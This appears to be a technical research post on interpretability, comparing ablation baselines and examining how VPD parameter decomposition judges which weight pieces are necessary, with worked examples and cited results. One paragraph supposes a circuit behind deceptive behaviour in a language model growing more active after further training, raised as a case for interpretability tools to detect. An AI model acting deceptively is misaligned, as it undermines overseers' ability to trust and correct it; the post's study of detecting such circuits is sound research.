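*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 influential neurons, selected separately for each question, to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the selected neurons the values they took on other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations barely varied between questions, with a typical size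 of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model relied on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular question.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the general difference between zeroing an activation and replacing it with its mean. An activation is its mean plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zeroing removes both, while substituting the mean removes only the deviation.

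Neither choice is always the milder one. Suppose part P contributes 9 to an output on half of the inputs and 11 on the rest. Part Q has an activation of 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the others, and later layers cap its contribution at 1. The average squared errors are:

| Replacement | Part P | Part Q |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.90 |
| Resampled | 2 | 0.18 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0.09 |

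The mean works well for P but badly for Q, because Q's mean activation is 1, which is enough to reach the cap on every input.

The last row is optimal ablation. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), start from the question of how well the model could have done on a task without the part. They replace the part's activation with the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb E_{X\sim\mathcal D}\;L\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big),$$

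where $\mathcal D$ is the set of task inputs, $M(X)$ is the original output, $M_A(X,a)$ is the output with part $A$ fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. In practice, gradient descent finds the constant. The benchmark *MIB* (2025), for instance, starts from the mean and takes up to 1,000 steps.

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average error than the best constant. A random replacement's error averages the errors of its possible values, and each of those is at least as large as the best constant's.

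The argument for this method is that replacing a part can do damage in two ways. It deletes the information the part carried about the input, and it may also "spoof" later layers by passing them false information or a combination of activations that never occurred in training. All replacements that ignore the input delete the same information, so if one of them does more damage than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing and doesn't measure what the part contributed.

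This excess can be large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks on Wang and colleagues' name-completion task. For the median part, replacing its output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the mean and 18% as much as resampling.

The choice of replacement also changes how good a circuit looks. Under the other replacements, an optimizer found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-built one and 84–85% less error. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error than the hand-built one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, with resampling, circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs used to extract them, in every model tested. This advantage vanished with zeroing and was not statistically significant with means.

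Some measurements depend less on the replacement rule. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads under four such rules. The chance of ranking a backup above another head stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 with their score, but ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 when they ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone.

Optimal ablation doesn't carry over directly to parameter decomposition, which asks what the network needs on one input. If $\mathcal D$ contains a single input, the best constant for a part is its own activation on that input, so ablating the part changes nothing and no part would ever be necessary. One could fit the constants on a large body of text and then test single inputs, but the best constant for a part also depends on which other parts are missing. Li and Janson consider it intractable to refit the constants for every candidate circuit, and the any-combination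 test covers far more cases.

### Does removing weights avoid the choice?

Bushnaq and colleagues write that their method operates on parameters and so avoids the need to choose a baseline in activation space. The algebra suggests otherwise. Removing a subcomponent from a matrix gives

$$(W-UV^\top)x=Wx-U\,(V\cdot x),$$

which is exactly what one gets by setting the inner activation $V\cdot x$ to zero. A mask of 0.4 likewise multiplies the inner activation by 0.4. The method does have a baseline, and the baseline is zero.

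There are two good replies to this. The first is that zero is special for weights in a way that it isn't for activations. Replacing $V\cdot x$ with its mean would add the same vector to the output on every input, which no weight matrix can do, because a matrix always maps a zero input to a zero output. By contrast, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, every combination of their pieces gives weights that the original architecture could have had.

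The second reply is that VPD trains its subcomponents so that setting one to zero does as little harm as possible wherever the method marks it as unimportant. An ordinary ablation study uses parts that were not trained for ablation, so zero may not be a reasonable value for them.

But this second reply covers only the unimportant subcomponents. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1, the network may depend on the information it carries or only on a constant it happens to supply. A subcomponent whose inner activation was close to 2.5 at every position, like Yavuz's neurons, could count as necessary everywhere while carrying almost no information about the text. That result is correct for finding which weights the network uses, but it would mislead someone looking for where the network stores a particular fact. The problem should be smaller for subcomponents that respond only rarely, since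 these resemble part Q, for which zero is nearly the best constant.

### Which output has to stay the same

VPD requires the masked model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token at every position. A subcomponent that acts at "princess" in "The princess lost" can therefore count as necessary because it helps predict the word right after it, even if it doesn't help predict "her" two words later.

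In the bracket example, whether a part is necessary depends on what counts as the same output. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the two MLP subcomponents that matter most for predicting ">", much of the lost probability went to other delimiters such as ")". They suggest that these subcomponents single out the right kind of bracket. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a removal lowers the probability of ">" from 0.55 to 0.16, raises that of ")" from 0.20 to 0.59 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The KL divergence is then about 0.46, so the removed part is necessary by VPD's standard. But the probability that the model closes the bracket with either delimiter is still 0.75, so the part is unnecessary for someone who only wants to know how the model decides to close brackets.

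The ablated model can also be compared with the correct answers instead of the original outputs. If a part causes a mistake, removing it makes the model more accurate, so the part appears harmful. VPD compares with the original outputs, so by its standard the part is necessary, because without it the model would no longer make the same mistake. VPD's choice seems right for explaining a model, since an explanation has to cover the errors too.

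Many studies use a simpler test, whether the model's answer flips, but this makes necessity depend on the model's confidence. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba, and often a few of the 12 were enough. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 for each question. For some questions where the full set flipped the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it too. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer's lead was below 4 points, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. That is to be expected, because a small lead takes less to overturn, but the result is only suggestive because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the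 results.

VPD does not require activations inside the network to match the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that reproducing them perfectly would include noise from superposition that doesn't affect the output. In a separate run, adding a penalty for mismatched internal activations reduced their mean squared error only from 0.41 to 0.33, so training on the final output alone already achieves most of the match that direct training does.

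### Acting strongly without being necessary

A subcomponent can have a large activation but low causal importance, because later parts of the network may suppress its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this to be common, since superposition makes directions overlap, which causes subcomponents to activate on many unrelated inputs.

A language model labels what each subcomponent does, using up to 30 example texts marked with the subcomponent's causal importance and activation. The model is instructed to rely mainly on causal importance and to treat strong activations with low importance as background.

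The background matters, though, to anyone who wants to edit the weights. An importance of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent or turn it down, but not that one can replace it with something else. In the earlier 2×2 example, subcomponent 2 has an importance of 0 on the input (−1, −2), but its inner activation there is 1. If someone changes its output vector $U_2$ from (1, −1) to (10, 10) to alter the model's behaviour on other inputs, the matrix now outputs (4, 7) on this one. The later ReLU blocked the original subcomponent's effect, but it lets both of these numbers through, so editing an "unnecessary" subcomponent has changed the output.

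Bushnaq and colleagues made an edit of this kind to a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons. They rewrote its output vector to favour the letter "o", so that the model would predict surprised faces. The subcomponent had little or no activation elsewhere, even on the same characters in other contexts, which should keep the edit from affecting the model's other predictions. Fine-tuning on 947 examples still had fewer side effects than the edit, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a favourable case.

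### Pieces that the network always uses

Parameter decomposition separates mechanisms by finding weights that the network needs on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise it would have no separable parts. The choice of training text is therefore part of the definition, because it determines which pieces there are to test.

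The 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, splits into rank-one pieces in more than one way:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Call these the coordinate split and the diagonal split. The number of necessary pieces per input is:

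| Inputs | Coordinate split | Diagonal split |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

The minimality penalty therefore favours the coordinate split on the first pair of inputs and the diagonal split on the second, even though the matrix is the same in both cases. If (1, 1) were the only input, the second diagonal piece would never be necessary, and a researcher might conclude that the matrix performs only one computation.

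This is a particular problem for circuits in constant use. An extreme case is the pair of subcomponents that makes VPD's language model attend to the previous token. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduces attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query subcomponents does not. But the importances did little to reveal what the pair does, which Bushnaq and colleagues worked out from the weights and attention patterns. For a more selective attention behaviour, they could study what information moved at the positions where its key subcomponent was important, but this filter doesn't help when a subcomponent is important almost everywhere.

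The commenter who worried about constantly used circuits also pointed out that how often a circuit is used can change. A circuit behind deceptive behaviour might be used on about one token in 10,000 of ordinary text, but far more often after further training if it was driving the model's behaviour by then. Bushnaq and colleagues expect circuits to be separable in theory as long as they are idle some of the time, but they don't know whether the current method can separate circuits that are used very often.

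The natural remedy is to include text that doesn't use the circuit. For a further-trained model, for example, this could mean including ordinary text alongside its conversations. This conflicts with their idea of saving computation by decomposing a model on only the kind of text of interest. The narrower the range of text, the more mechanisms the network uses on all of it, and the less evidence there is for telling them apart.

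### Two pieces or one

Whether a piece counts as necessary also depends on how finely the weights are divided. If two subcomponents are removable in any combination, their sum is removable too, but the reverse doesn't hold. In the cancelling pair, the squared error under masks $m_A$ and $m_B$ is $(m_A-m_B)^2$. If the masks vary independently, the error reaches 1 when one subcomponent is kept and the other fully removed. Masking the sum as a single piece forces $m_A=m_B$, so the error is always 0.

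Grouping the pair into one component after training doesn't relax the requirement. VPD counts a component as important wherever at least one of its subcomponents is, so the pair still counts as necessary even though the whole component can be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future methods could group subcomponents during training and ablate each group as a unit.

Their grouping method looks for the shortest description of which components the network uses. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups to reduce the cost

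$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of components, $s_i$ is the number of positions where component $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term is the cost of naming the component at each use, and the second is the cost of describing its contents. Merging two subcomponents that are equally often important lowers the total if

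$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $q$ is the share of one's uses that coincide with the other's. With 10,000 components, $\alpha=1$ would merge a pair that coincides more than 13% of the time, while $\alpha=10$ would require 60%. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune $\alpha$ carefully.

Grouping can also make a subcomponent count as necessary at positions where it didn't before. Suppose two subcomponents are each important at 100 positions, 60 of which they share. The merged component is important at 140 positions, so each subcomponent now counts as necessary at 40 positions where the network doesn't need it. The method can also miss real groups, because it merges only subcomponents that are important at the same positions. For example, the query and key parts of one attention mechanism may never be important at the same position.

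### Would another training run find the same pieces?

If a network has one true set of mechanisms, repeated runs of a good method should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and compared the results by mean maximum cosine similarity, which is the average similarity between each subcomponent in one run and its closest match in another. A value of 1 means every subcomponent has an exact counterpart.

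| What they compared | Similarity between runs | Same measure before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, $U$ vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, $V$ vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD, components after grouping | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.81 | – |
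| Cross-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.61 | – |

Transcoders are activation-based methods that approximate MLP layers with wider layers in which few units are active at once. The figure for whole pieces is lower than those for the vectors because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their $U$ and $V$ vectors, so a piece has to match in both its input and output directions.

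VPD's agreement between runs is far above chance but well below what one would expect if each run recovered the same mechanisms. An average of 0.28 could mean that about a quarter of the pieces recur almost exactly and the rest don't recur, or that nearly all of them recur loosely. The first would be much better, because researchers could then keep the pieces that recur.

The low agreement also weakens one piece of evidence that VPD doesn't split features. Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many pieces in a small decomposition had more than one close match (an output vector with a cosine similarity above 0.5) in a larger one. The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But the best match for a VPD output vector has an average similarity of just 0.48 between runs of the same size, so many pieces probably have no close match, and the test can't detect a split in those cases.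 Their other evidence doesn't have this problem. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when they made eight times as many available.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct, either. Singular value decomposition gives essentially the same pieces every time, whether or not they correspond to anything the network does. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give the similarity figures. They doubt that there has to be one correct decomposition, and think there may be a whole space of equally good, mechanistically faithful ones. Their reason is that neural networks learn well partly because so many different settings of the weights work. This is plausible, but a training problem could have many good solutions without each finished network having many good descriptions. The identity matrix is a more direct example of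 equally good decompositions. If all four inputs in the earlier table are equally common, the coordinate and diagonal splits both need 1.5 pieces on average, but the similarity between a piece of one and a piece of the other is only 0.5 in absolute value.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats this as a question of identifiability, the statistical term for whether the data and assumptions determine a single answer. It uses networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, while others propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Neither approach gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the network's responses to interventions, and a single algorithm could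 match in several places. Parameter decomposition may have the same problem, but the paper did not test this, because its explanations were logic circuits rather than pieces of weight matrices.

The paper suggests that we could stop requiring uniqueness and accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or lets us control it. Alternatively, we could add criteria until fewer explanations pass. VPD already does this, since adversarial ablation and the frequency penalty both rule out decompositions that SPD would have allowed, but different runs of VPD still produce different decompositions.

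Two runs with different seeds can produce different lists of necessary subcomponents without disagreeing about the result of any single ablation. Whether removing a particular rank-one matrix from $W$ changes the network's output on a particular input doesn't depend on the seed. The seed affects which rank-one matrices the method tests and which others it removes alongside them.
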